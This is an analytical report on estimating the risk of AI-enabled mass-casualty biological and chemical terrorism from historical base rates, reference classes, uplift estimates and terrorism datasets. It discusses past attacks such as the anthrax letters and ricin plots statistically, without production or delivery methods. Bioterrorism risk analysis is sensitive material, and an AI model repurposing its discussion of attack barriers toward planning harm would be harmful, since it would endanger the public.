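# Using the historical record of mass-casualty terrorism to estimate the risk of AI misuse

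## Base rates, priors and the question of AI misuse

Analysts who estimate the risk of AI misuse often start from the history of terrorism. AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Much of the concern is about mass-casualty attacks, which are meant to kill or injure many people, using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These analysts count how often people have carried out such attacks, turn the count into a yearly probability, and adjust that probability for whatever has changed since, including the arrival of capable AI.

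In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the number of biological attacks in history at under a couple of dozen. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Yet the large AI developers all test their models for the ability to help with such an attack, and government institutes in the US and Britain work on the same problem. In December 2025, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices do severe biological harm. A few weeks later, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4.6 model because of the capabilities it had shown, while acknowledging that it did not know how test results carry over to the real world.

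A nearly empty historical record is compatible with a serious present risk only under certain assumptions about why the record is nearly empty. Much of the work in estimating the risk is making those assumptions explicit.

### The terms, and a rule for changing one's mind

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per year, per person or per attempt. To compute one, an analyst needs a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to supply the rate. The choice of class matters a great deal. The worst case is September 11, 2001, with about 3,000 dead, if the class is all terrorist attacks, but it is the anthrax letters, with five dead, if the class is biological attacks by individuals or small groups.

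A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a particular piece of new evidence into account. People often use a base rate, which is a count divided by years or people, as their prior. But a prior is a judgement, so it may already include a correction for, say, plots that never became public.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence should make. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

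posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an analyst believes that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is either 5% or 0.5%, and gives the 5% figure a 20% chance of being right. The prior odds on the 5% figure are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Twenty years then pass without an attack. The probability of this is about 0.36 if the yearly chance is 5% and about 0.90 if it is 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.4, and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. The 5% figure now has about a 9% chance of being right, and the analyst's overall estimate of the chance of an attack in the next year falls from 1.4% to 0.9%.

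So two quiet decades are evidence of low risk, though weaker evidence than many people would guess. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance stayed the same for all twenty years and will be the same in the twenty-first year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. A base rate is calculated only from the first group.

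### Four factors

One way to loosen the grip of the past is to break the rate into parts and ask which parts are changing:

successful attacks per year = people × share who try × share able to succeed × share not stopped

Each share applies to the people left over from the step before, so the "share able to succeed" is the share among those who try, which may be quite different from the share among the general public. In an invented example, one in 50 million people tries in a given year, so a population of 100 million produces two attempts. If one in a hundred of those who try is able to succeed, and the authorities stop half of the able ones, the result is 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. If one in ten were able and the other numbers stayed the same, the result would be one attack a decade.

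Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a fuller model with the same structure. It covers lone actors, defined as individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from an organisation or state. It adds two final terms, the chance that a released pathogen starts an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti also calculates the risk separately for people with laboratory-biology doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else, because the more skilled groups are smaller. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes the same approach to cyberattacks, splitting the risk of a destructive attack into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage.

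AI could change any of the four factors. It might lower the cost of an attempt, so that more people could afford one. It might increase the share who try, by making this kind of attack more prominent in people's minds or by making success look possible. Righetti's scenario with strong AI assistance allows for some of this by doubling the share who try among people without a doctorate. Help with planning and avoiding notice would raise the share whom nobody stops. Safeguards and better screening work against these increases, and several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

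Most of the argument, however, concerns the able share. AI's effect on it is called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that comes from AI, compared with the tools otherwise available. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the experiment that would measure uplift directly. Determined amateurs would get basic equipment, public sources and an AI model, a control group would get the same things without the model, and researchers would count how many people in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks, and the results so far are mixed.

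Uplift can look modest or large depending on how it is stated. Righetti's main scenario raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could complete the laboratory work from about 1% to about 11%, which is a gain of ten percentage points, or an elevenfold increase. The multiple is the relevant figure when risk is estimated as a product of factors.

### Two readings of a quiet record

People who find the record reassuring can point to reasons why attacks are rare, as well as to the low count. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have spent decades in laboratories, and concludes that attacks are rare mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a spreading virus, and cannot protect friends from it without giving the plan away. For almost any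 purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes some of these alternatives easier too, so Olvera thinks it has not yet done much to change an attacker's choice of weapon.

Many people could already attempt a biological attack but do not. The US alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, and more people have advanced training in biology now than in 2001. If lack of expertise were the only obstacle, this growth should have led to more attacks by now.

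The opposing argument starts from Karnofsky's observation that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer have both the expertise and the wish to use it. On this view, the world has been safe largely because people who can make these weapons rarely want to use them. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give the missing expertise to people who do want to use them.

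The philosopher Toby Ord made a version of this argument about biotechnology, rather than AI, on episode 72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2020. Ord accepts that when almost nothing prevents some terrible act and it still does not happen, that is some evidence that people rarely want to do it. But if a hundred times as many people gain the ability as have ever had it, Ord thinks the track record of the earlier, small and unusual group is a very poor guide to what the larger one will do. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, added that the earlier group had been selected for stability, because someone who needs to become a professor before gaining access to a technology has had to hold a life together for a long time.

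In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the point to AI, warning in an essay quoted by Gizmodo that it could raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a PhD virologist. His position also contains an answer to Olvera. In a passage in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei argues that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably and irrationally, and a cost-benefit comparison of weapons may not describe them well. How many such people there are, and what they want, is disputed.

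In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that wider access to biotechnology does not by itself mean that more people could cause a catastrophe, and that Ord offers little further argument for the link. Thorstad cites specialists who expect any real attack to use a poor strain and crude delivery, and to kill far fewer people than the scenarios suggest. This is a fair objection to Ord's estimate of a one-in-thirty chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It has less force against an estimate with a lower threshold, such as an attack that kills thousands.

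Much depends on how many people are already capable of an attack, and nobody knows that number well. Olvera asked two experts to estimate it for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with industry included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether long unsupervised work would go unnoticed.

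The gap changes the meaning of the record. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one able person in 100,000 would carry out an attack in any given year. With 10,000 able people, 25 years without an attack would be a surprise, with a probability of about 8%. With 50 able people, the same quiet 25 years would be about 99% likely, and would hold almost no information about anyone's motives. Sharkey's figure therefore favours the reassuring reading and Montague's favours the argument from overlap. There is an irony here, since the people who think these weapons hardest to make have the least reason to take comfort from the lack of attacks. (They may still doubt that AI can remove barriers that high.)

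Both camps could accept the same base rate and still disagree about the future. If AI multiplies the share of would-be attackers who are able to carry out an attack by ten, and the other factors stay the same, the yearly rate rises tenfold, regardless of why attacks were rare before. Because the historical record implies a low starting rate, the new rate may still be low. But the record doesn't show which factor kept the rate low. Batalis contrasts this with cybersecurity, where analysts have a huge sample of successful and failed attacks. There are so few biological cases that it is hard to say whether lack of knowledge was ever the real barrier.

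### Who uses the estimates

AI developers are the most immediate users of such estimates. Several have adopted what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments, under which a company delays releasing a model that has a given dangerous capability until given protections are in place. To choose candidate capabilities for these commitments, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion, and tested them with rough estimates of likelihood and harm. Righetti's model translates a test result into a risk. In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone actor is 0.15% without the AI assistance and about 1% with it, if there are no further protections. Righetti values the difference at roughly $100 billion a year in expected harm, enough to count as "severe" under OpenAI's safety framework.

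Governments need the figures to rank this danger against others, as Britain does in its National Risk Register, and to prepare for losses that would fall on the public. Insurers need them to set prices. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already has insurers estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks of a kind that has never occurred. None of these users can base a decision on the figures alone. Attacks are so rare that many specialists in terrorism risk want any figure to come with a qualitative account of the threat, and Karnofsky expects judgement calls about likelihood and tolerable risk to play a large part however good the modelling becomes.

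To estimate the risk, an analyst first defines the event and its threshold, chooses comparable cases, counts them, and converts the count into a yearly probability. The analyst then considers the separate factors: how difficult past attackers found the task, how many people would try, and how many the authorities would stop. The analyst also checks expectations about AI against the effects of earlier technologies on terrorism, and uses trials to measure uplift. Finally, the analyst combines the parts, compares the result with the forecasts of specialists and skilled generalists, and revises it as evidence comes in.

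## Defining the event and choosing comparable cases

Estimating "the risk of a bioterrorist attack" requires defining what counts as one. The phrase covers both a letter containing a trace of ricin and an epidemic that kills millions. The historical record includes a number of ricin cases but no epidemic that terrorists started. An analyst therefore has to specify who acts, with what weapon, on purpose or not, where, over what period, and with how much harm before counting cases.

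### The choices

The death threshold often matters most. A high threshold focuses the analysis on the events that account for most of the expected harm. Righetti points out that raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. Terrorists would have to carry out ten attacks a year, each killing 100 people, to cause even 1,000 annual deaths with attacks that do not spread. Biological attacks killed nine people in total from 1970 to 2019.

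The case for a low threshold is that smaller events leave a record, and forecasters find out sooner whether they were right. Low and high thresholds give very different estimates. In *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 160 forecasters put the chance at 25%. The forecast is 3% on a related question about whether an engineered pandemic will have infected a billion people by five years after human-level AI arrives. Both questions count infections, not deaths.

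Pooling chemical and biological weapons gives more cases, and the same chatbot might help with either. But a chemical, or a germ such as anthrax that rarely passes between people, harms only the people directly exposed to it, so the toll depends on how much the attacker can make and spread. A contagious pathogen can spread widely after infecting only a handful of people. Anthrax could in principle kill as many people as a pandemic. The US Office of Technology Assessment calculated in 1993 that a very large airborne attack on Washington might kill between 130,000 and 3 million, though Righetti thinks only a group with substantial resources could mount one. Because attackers face different obstacles with contagious and non-contagious weapons, AI's effect on those obstacles probably differs too, and a pooled rate hides this.

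Righetti restricts the estimate to lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could do more to increase their chances of success. A limit of five people keeps Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 letters, but it excludes informative cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. A definition that includes groups and states would be more useful for preparing hospitals for an outbreak, since the number of people behind it matters little for that purpose.

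Accidents are harder to place. A laboratory leak and an attack that kill the same number of people are equally bad for public health, and investigators may never establish which of them happened. An estimate of AI misuse, however, concerns people who mean harm, and stricter laboratory safety would do little to stop them. Including accidents can change the figure noticeably. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. Their median forecast was 0.68 laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, alongside two attacks of that size with biological weapons. (The fraction arises partly because an expert panel would judge each outbreak, and one with a 30% chance of being a leak would count as 0.3 of an event.)

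Limiting the cases to the United States would give better records than most countries keep, but a contagious disease crosses borders, and American rates may not hold elsewhere. The US rate of mass public shootings, for instance, is four to six times that of the rest of the world.

Yearly figures suit decisions that come up often, such as whether to release a new model. Figures for a century make small risks visible, but readers may be tempted to divide them by a hundred. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) tries out a pessimistic forecast for an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity: 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. No single yearly rate fits this forecast, because the risk works out at roughly 0.7% a year until 2030, 0.3% for the next two decades and 0.4% after that.

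Counting attempts gives a larger sample than counting successes. It also suits the question of AI misuse, because AI's main effect may be to help attempts succeed that would otherwise have failed. But attempts are easy to miss. The US has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The definition of an attempt also needs a minimum level of effort, which Righetti sets at one month, because otherwise an evening's reading might count.

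### The definitions behind the best-known figures

Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons draws on Righetti's estimate or on surveys of specialists and superforecasters. One prominent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots. The institute also ran the 2022 tournament and a 2026 survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

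| Source | Who or what causes it | Threshold | Period | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone actors (up to five people) who release a contagious pathogen on purpose | Over 10,000 excess deaths within three years | Any one year | Probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Probability |
| Parry and colleagues, 2026 survey | Human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | Probability |
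| Williams, 2022 tournament: weapons | Non-state actors and states, in separate questions | 1,000 deaths; 100,000 deaths | To 2050 | Expected number of events |
| Williams, 2022 tournament: leaks | Escape from a laboratory | 1,000 deaths | To 2050 | Expected number of events |
| Williams, 2022 tournament: engineered pathogens | Genetically engineered pathogen | Over 1% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Probability |
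| Williams, surveys before and after the tournament | Engineered and natural pathogens, in separate questions | At least 10% of humanity within five years; fewer than 5,000 people left alive | To 2100 | Probability |

Righetti's figure without AI assistance is 0.15% a year, and the median expert in the 2025 survey gave 0.3%. The two figures are for different events, so they don't show that the experts think the risk is twice as high, or that the two sources roughly agree. An epidemic that a lone actor started and that killed 50,000 people would count only under Righetti's definition, while a state's weapon that killed a million would count only under the institute's. If one definition included everything covered by the other, the probability of the broader event would have to be at least as high. These definitions only overlap, so neither figure sets a limit on the other.

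To convert Righetti's number into the institute's, we would have to remove the smaller epidemics and add those caused by organised groups, states and, if "human-caused" meant the same in 2025 as in 2026, accidents. Removing the smaller epidemics may change the number little, because Righetti expects an epidemic that takes off to kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The additions could be large, and Righetti's model does not cover them.

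The $1 trillion test in the 2026 survey widens the definition of the event further, though perhaps not by much. Righetti estimates from the economic literature that a pandemic causes about $570,000 of economic damage per death. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $57 billion, so an outbreak would qualify on economic damage alone only if it were unusually expensive for its death toll. The median answer in 2026, before respondents saw any new evidence, was again 0.3%. The extra test may make almost no difference, or respondents may have answered the general question without considering its exact terms.

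The tournament figures are even less comparable because they are expected numbers of events, which can exceed one, rather than probabilities. They also depend heavily on the death threshold. The median superforecaster expected one non-state attack with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, but only 0.038 with at least 100,000, so anyone who quotes the tournament without the threshold could be wrong by a factor of 26. Williams also lists six estimates of extinction-level biological risk, which run from 0.01% to 3.3%. Their outcomes include human extinction, a 95% fall in population and "existential catastrophe", and their end dates range from 2100 to 2120, so some of the spread may come from these differences rather than from disagreement about biology.

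### Narrow and broad classes

After defining the event, the analyst needs comparable past cases. The tournament's forecasters disagreed about which ones to use. Some wanted only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected uses, or even cases where someone might have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most settled on events that would have met the question's own definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions. The exception was state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, where they could count Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. The median superforecaster still expected one large non-state attack by 2050 despite a base rate of zero, so that forecast must have come mostly from something other than the count of past cases.

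The table below shows how much the choice can change a rate. The first four counts come from the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, as Righetti reports them. The fifth comes from a separate case review by the researcher Rose Hadshar. For simplicity, each count is divided by thirty years, the period Righetti uses for the fifth.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to obtain any CBRN weapon | 581 | One every 19 days |
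| Attempt to obtain a biological agent | 130 | One every 12 weeks |
| The same, by an individual | 48 | One every 7–8 months |
| The same, by an individual who succeeded in obtaining it | 10 | One every 3 years |
| Science or engineering graduate who might have pursued a contagious pathogen, had it been feasible | About 2 | One every 15 years |
| Deliberate epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0 | None |

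The rate falls by a factor of nearly 300 from the top row to the fifth. All the rows are valid, but a police force planning its workload might want the first, while an AI developer worried about epidemics needs something close to the last two.

The narrow rows are relevant but contain few or no cases. An empty row is only weak evidence of a low rate, and where there are two cases, reclassifying one halves the rate. A narrow class also still requires judgement, because someone had to decide that those two people might have switched to a contagious pathogen.

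A broad class seems to solve the problem of small numbers. But to use it, the analyst has to make a correction:

rate of the target event = rate of the broad class × share of the broad class that resembles the target

With 581 cases, the first term has little sampling error. If the analyst takes the second term, the share, from the record, it is 2 in 581, and the estimate depends on the same two cases as before. If the analyst guesses the share, the estimate's accuracy depends on that guess. A broad class therefore adds information only when the analyst knows something about the share from another source.

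Righetti uses several reference classes and says in which direction each probably errs. The CBRN cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Publicly known attempts to assassinate US presidents, which are more numerous but have much less to do with viruses, suggest about 0.1. Murder-suicides by airline pilots occur about once per 3 million pilot-years, and Righetti treats this rate as a ceiling because crashing a plane takes far less preparation than making a virus. The resulting range is wide, but people can sensibly debate whether epidemic terrorism is rarer than pilot murder-suicide, whereas a bare probability gives them no such comparison.

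### Signs of a mismatch

The quickest way to check a reference class is to apply it to the past. In the database, the perpetrators obtained an agent in 26 of the 130 biological attempts. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives about five epidemics caused by terrorists in thirty years, but there were none. Each number may be reasonable for its own class, but they should not be multiplied, because the 20% applies to the release of a contagious virus and most known biological attacks involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin.

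Another warning sign is that cases were chosen for how they turned out. To estimate how often a capable attacker gets past practical obstacles, Righetti looks at a study of 23 sophisticated, high-value heists, of which 18 succeeded (78%), and at 32 plots against US presidents, of which two injured the target (6%). Righetti uses these rates only as outer limits, because people who study impressive heists tend to pick ones that worked, and presidents have exceptional protection.

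A rate is also suspect when it depends on the start date or a single disputed case. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an average from either period would be wrong for the other. For state attacks with over 100,000 deaths, the base rate is zero unless the analyst counts the siege of Caffa in 1346, which by some accounts brought the Black Death to Europe. Williams cites historians who think the siege was probably unimportant to the plague's spread.

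The conditions behind the old cases may also no longer hold. One tournament team noted that many of the worst epidemics in history struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. Because the world is now so connected, a comparable death toll would require a pathogen new to humans. Capable AI could likewise make terrorists' past failures less relevant to whether future attacks succeed, though the same cases may remain a fair guide to how many people attempt them.

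## Counting chemical and biological attacks

Base rates for chemical and biological terrorism come from a few lists that researchers compiled, mostly from news reports and other public sources. The lists follow different rules about what to include, so a rate calculated from the number of attacks in one list and the death toll in another may not match any real set of events.

### The main lists

The largest dataset is the Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains it. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), a private security agency collected the first 28 years of records, two research institutes followed, and START has collected them since November 2011. The files for 1993 were lost, and staff later found sources for only about 15% of that year's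 attacks. They left out the whole year so that nobody would mistake it for one with few attacks. START also warns that shifts in the numbers around 1998, 2008 and 2012 may partly reflect changes in who collected the data.

Tin and colleagues (2022) searched this database and found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review that ranks bioterrorism among the gravest biosecurity threats, gives the same count. Righetti points out that the database may leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters gave up. The count is therefore a much better measure of uses than of attempts.

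Righetti took the counts of CBRN attempts from START's second list, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. START explains on its *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal* that earlier datasets were too narrow, contained too little about each event, or were compiled with little effort to check that the events had happened. To qualify, an event must be deliberate, involve violence or at least a plan or threat of it, be the work of people acting independently of a state, and show some sign of an ideological motive. Plots that never became attacks also qualify.

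Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events in this database between 1990 and mid-2024. In 284 of them somebody carried out or tried to carry out an attack. The other 309 were plots that the perpetrators abandoned or the authorities stopped. Biological agents feature in 22% of all events but in only 10% of the attacks, or 28 cases. START knows of 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. It has confirmed deaths in 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23%. (Binder's text gives 31.3%, which does not fit the counts beside it.)

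W. Seth Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* covers only biological agents. It goes back to 1900, ends before the anthrax letters of 2001, and includes ordinary criminals as well as terrorists. Righetti takes from it 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quotes a later count, from a 2015 risk analysis, of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015, or about one of each per year. Other estimates of the past frequency vary tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5 a year.

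### Plots, acquisitions and attacks

Righetti treats 263 of the 581 CBRN events in the Maryland data, and 26 of the 130 biological ones, as successful attempts to obtain a weapon. Binder's counts, from a slightly later version of the same database, suggest a different interpretation.

| Righetti's description | Righetti's count | Closest count in Binder | What Binder is counting |
|---|---|---|---|
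| Attempts to obtain any CBRN weapon | 581 | 593 | All events, including plots |
| Successful attempts | 263 | 284 | Attacks and attempted attacks |
| Attempts to obtain a biological weapon | 130 | About 132 | All biological events |
| Successful biological attempts | 26 | 28 | Biological attacks and attempted attacks |
| Attempts by individuals | 82 | About 84 | All events involving individuals |

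The match is close in every row, so Righetti's "successes" are very probably cases in which somebody used an agent or tried to, excluding people who obtained one but never used it. The mistake is easy to make because Binder's breakdown by ideology uses the heading "success" for the share of events that reached an attack.

Some of the 130 biological "attempts" may have been little more than conversations. A chart of START's data in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* sorts events into three stages. "Attack" means that the perpetrators used an agent, "possession" means that they acquired one but did not use it, and "plot/pursuit" covers everything earlier, starting with a group merely discussing the possibility.

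Both corrections imply that Righetti's 20% is probably too low for the share of serious biological attempts in the database that led to an acquisition. If 26 is the number of uses, the number of acquisitions must be at least that high and is probably higher. If some of the 130 never made a serious attempt, the denominator should be smaller. Carus's cases give 57%, but with only 14 cases, two different outcomes would change that figure by 14 percentage points. Righetti thinks both figures may be too high, because failed attempts are harder to observe than successful ones. We can't tell from the published record whether the true share is nearer 10% or 50%.

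About half of the biological events involve toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and which can't spread from one victim to the next. According to Binder, nobody has used or tried to use any other kind of biological agent in an attack since 2011. Most of the 28 biological attacks are therefore poor evidence for estimating the risk of epidemics.

### The cases behind the totals

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult, which had a commune in Oregon, contaminated food in local restaurants and grocery stores with *Salmonella*, as *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* recounts. They wanted to influence a local election. The poisonings made 751 people ill and killed nobody. This was the largest bioterrorist attack in US history by number of victims. Anyone who relies only on the Maryland event database will miss it, because the database begins six years later. The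 attack counts as a mass-casualty attack only if the threshold includes illness as well as deaths.

The anthrax letters account for five of the nine bioterrorism deaths that Tin and colleagues found in fifty years. Sources differ on the toll even though the FBI investigated the case for years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives 17 infections with five deaths, whereas the FBI counts 17 people sickened in addition to the five who died. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a government scientist with training and access that hardly any would-be attacker has. According to Righetti, he may have hoped to win political support for a vaccine programme. Someone compiling a dataset could reasonably classify the attack as a crime rather than terrorism, which would remove more than half of the recorded bioterrorism deaths.

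The other four deaths are hard to explain. Olvera counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, and the 2015 analysis found no other fatal incident between 1972 and 2014. Either the four deaths fall in the few years that these two counts don't cover, or the compilers disagree about whether those people died in bioterrorist attacks.

Ricin, a toxin, appears in many small cases, typically the work of one or two people. Olvera lists two attempts to send it by letter, neither of which killed anyone. In Britain, a couple planning a ricin attack in 2016 switched to a bomb. Binder notes that four of the five toxin attacks aimed at a US president since 2012 had purely criminal motives, so START left them out of the event database.

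Al-Qaeda and Islamic State mainly affect the count of chemical attacks. START's yearly totals surged in 2007, when al-Qaeda in Iraq was using chemical weapons, and again from 2014 to 2017, when its successor, Islamic State, was using them. Of the 284 attacks, 42 took place in Iraq. START also found 36 plots between 2015 and 2020 that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped, a rise that Binder connects with Islamic State's operations abroad. In one of these, a cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before the police intervened.

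The two groups achieved much less with biological weapons, and by Olvera's count neither has killed anyone with one. According to Righetti, both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as chemicals and anthrax. Rose Hadshar, whose case review Righetti used, put both groups among six "maybes" that might have pursued pandemic agents if such agents had been feasible. Peter Bergen, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), concludes that terrorists after September 11 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, though he expects AI and synthetic biology to put pathogens within reach of future terrorists.

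At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43%) took place close to an active insurgency, and Binder argues that researchers have long confused insurgents' use of these weapons with terrorists' use. Insurgent groups often have more money than terrorist groups and a more stable base. An estimate of what a lone actor could do with a chatbot should probably exclude these attacks, which would leave at most 162, many of them by organised groups. Individuals account for only 14% of all events in the database.

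### What the lists leave out

START uses only public sources, and its staff do not interview investigators. In the United States, state and local police have no duty to report an ideologically motivated plot they handle themselves, and they may prefer to keep it quiet. A person who gives up after a month of failed work may never be noticed. START knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks it possible that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into a chemical or biological one, though nobody has shown this.

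The US ricin cases suggest how large the gap might be. Righetti's figure of 0.3 public incidents a year comes from a list on Wikipedia. Some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. If they are right, some 250 people have had that intention since 2000, and the public record contains about 3% of them.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of list. START has a separate, experimental database of CBRN crimes without an ideological motive, which covers mainly 2014 to 2023. Binder's percentages imply that about 20 of its 71 events involved ricin. If the US share of those 20 matches the 62% US share of the whole database, there were about 12 American cases in roughly a decade, or a little over one a year. That is four times the Wikipedia rate, and it narrows the gap with the specialists' figure from thirtyfold to about eightfold. Different definitions may explain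 part of the remaining gap, since the specialists were talking about intentions and the databases contain events that somebody noticed.

The lists are much more complete for deadly attacks than for failed attempts, because an attack that kills dozens of people is hard to hide and a failed attempt in a garage is easy to miss. Multiplying every count by eight or thirty would therefore be a mistake, and the record may make attackers look more successful than they are. Suppose there were five times as many biological plots as the 132 in the Maryland database, and none of the missing ones reached an attack. The share reaching an attack would then fall from 21% to about 4%. This lower rate is only partly reassuring about AI, because a capable assistant might help the kind of people who failed unnoticed to succeed.

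Excluding criminals creates another gap. AI misuse does not require an ideology, and a poisoner with a grudge against an employer might ask a chatbot the same questions as a terrorist. The 71 events in the criminal database caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, more than half as many injuries as in the main database from about an eighth as many events. Binder also identifies 12 individuals, from a longer period, whose plots each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

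Coverage also varies by country. A third of the individuals START has identified operated in the United States, and Binder thinks the main reason is the openness of American courts. Of the 24 events in China, 22 come from 1998, when the government reported them as the work of one group. The list probably misses events there from the rest of the period.

Even when the perpetrators are known, the details most useful for estimating the risk of AI misuse are often missing. START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in its database of individuals, which makes it difficult to say how many of them failed because they lacked expertise that AI could now supply.

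### What the lists overstate

Vague interest is the most obvious source of inflation, but many of the incidents in counts of biocrime and bioterrorism are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Counting these incidents makes sense when estimating how often police will have to respond to a suspicious powder, but an estimate of how often somebody seriously tries to kill many people should leave most of them out.

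One campaign can also account for many entries in a database. The 22 Chinese events of 1998 all involved a single group, and nearly all of them count as attacks, so around 7% of the attacks in a worldwide database come from one government's report. An analyst who treats these events as 22 independent decisions to use a CBRN weapon will overestimate how often people make that decision.

Many of the recorded attackers probably did not want mass casualties. For example, the database includes 22 attacks by opponents of abortion and eight by animal-rights activists, and probably few of these were attempts at mass murder. Of the 48 biological events that involved individuals, Righetti found only 13 with an agent other than a toxin.

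Casualty totals are uncertain because some counts are missing and sources disagree on others. START could not establish the number of deaths in 28 of the 284 attacks or the number of injuries in 38. For Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives 5,500 injuries, while *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives 500. START probably uses a figure below 5,500 in its CBRN database, since otherwise the other 283 attacks would have injured only about 345 people in total.

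*Changing patterns* also counts 44 deaths in 353 chemical incidents, while START counts 546 over a shorter period. More than four-fifths of START's attacks involved chemicals, so the other agents it covers are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Much of the difference must come from which attacks the compilers included and how they recorded casualties. Anyone using a death toll as an input should give it a wide range.

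### Counts to use as inputs

The table lists plots, acquisitions and attacks separately. In the acquisition column, "at least" marks a minimum taken from the number of attacks, assuming that people who used an agent, or tried to, had first acquired one. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| Record | Period | Plots and attacks | Acquired an agent | Attacked or tried to | Deaths | Injuries |
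|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder: ideological, all CBRN | 1990 to mid-2024 | 593 | At least 284 | 284 | At least 546 | At least 5,845 |
| Binder: ideological, biological | 1990 to mid-2024 | About 132 | At least 28 | 28 | – | – |
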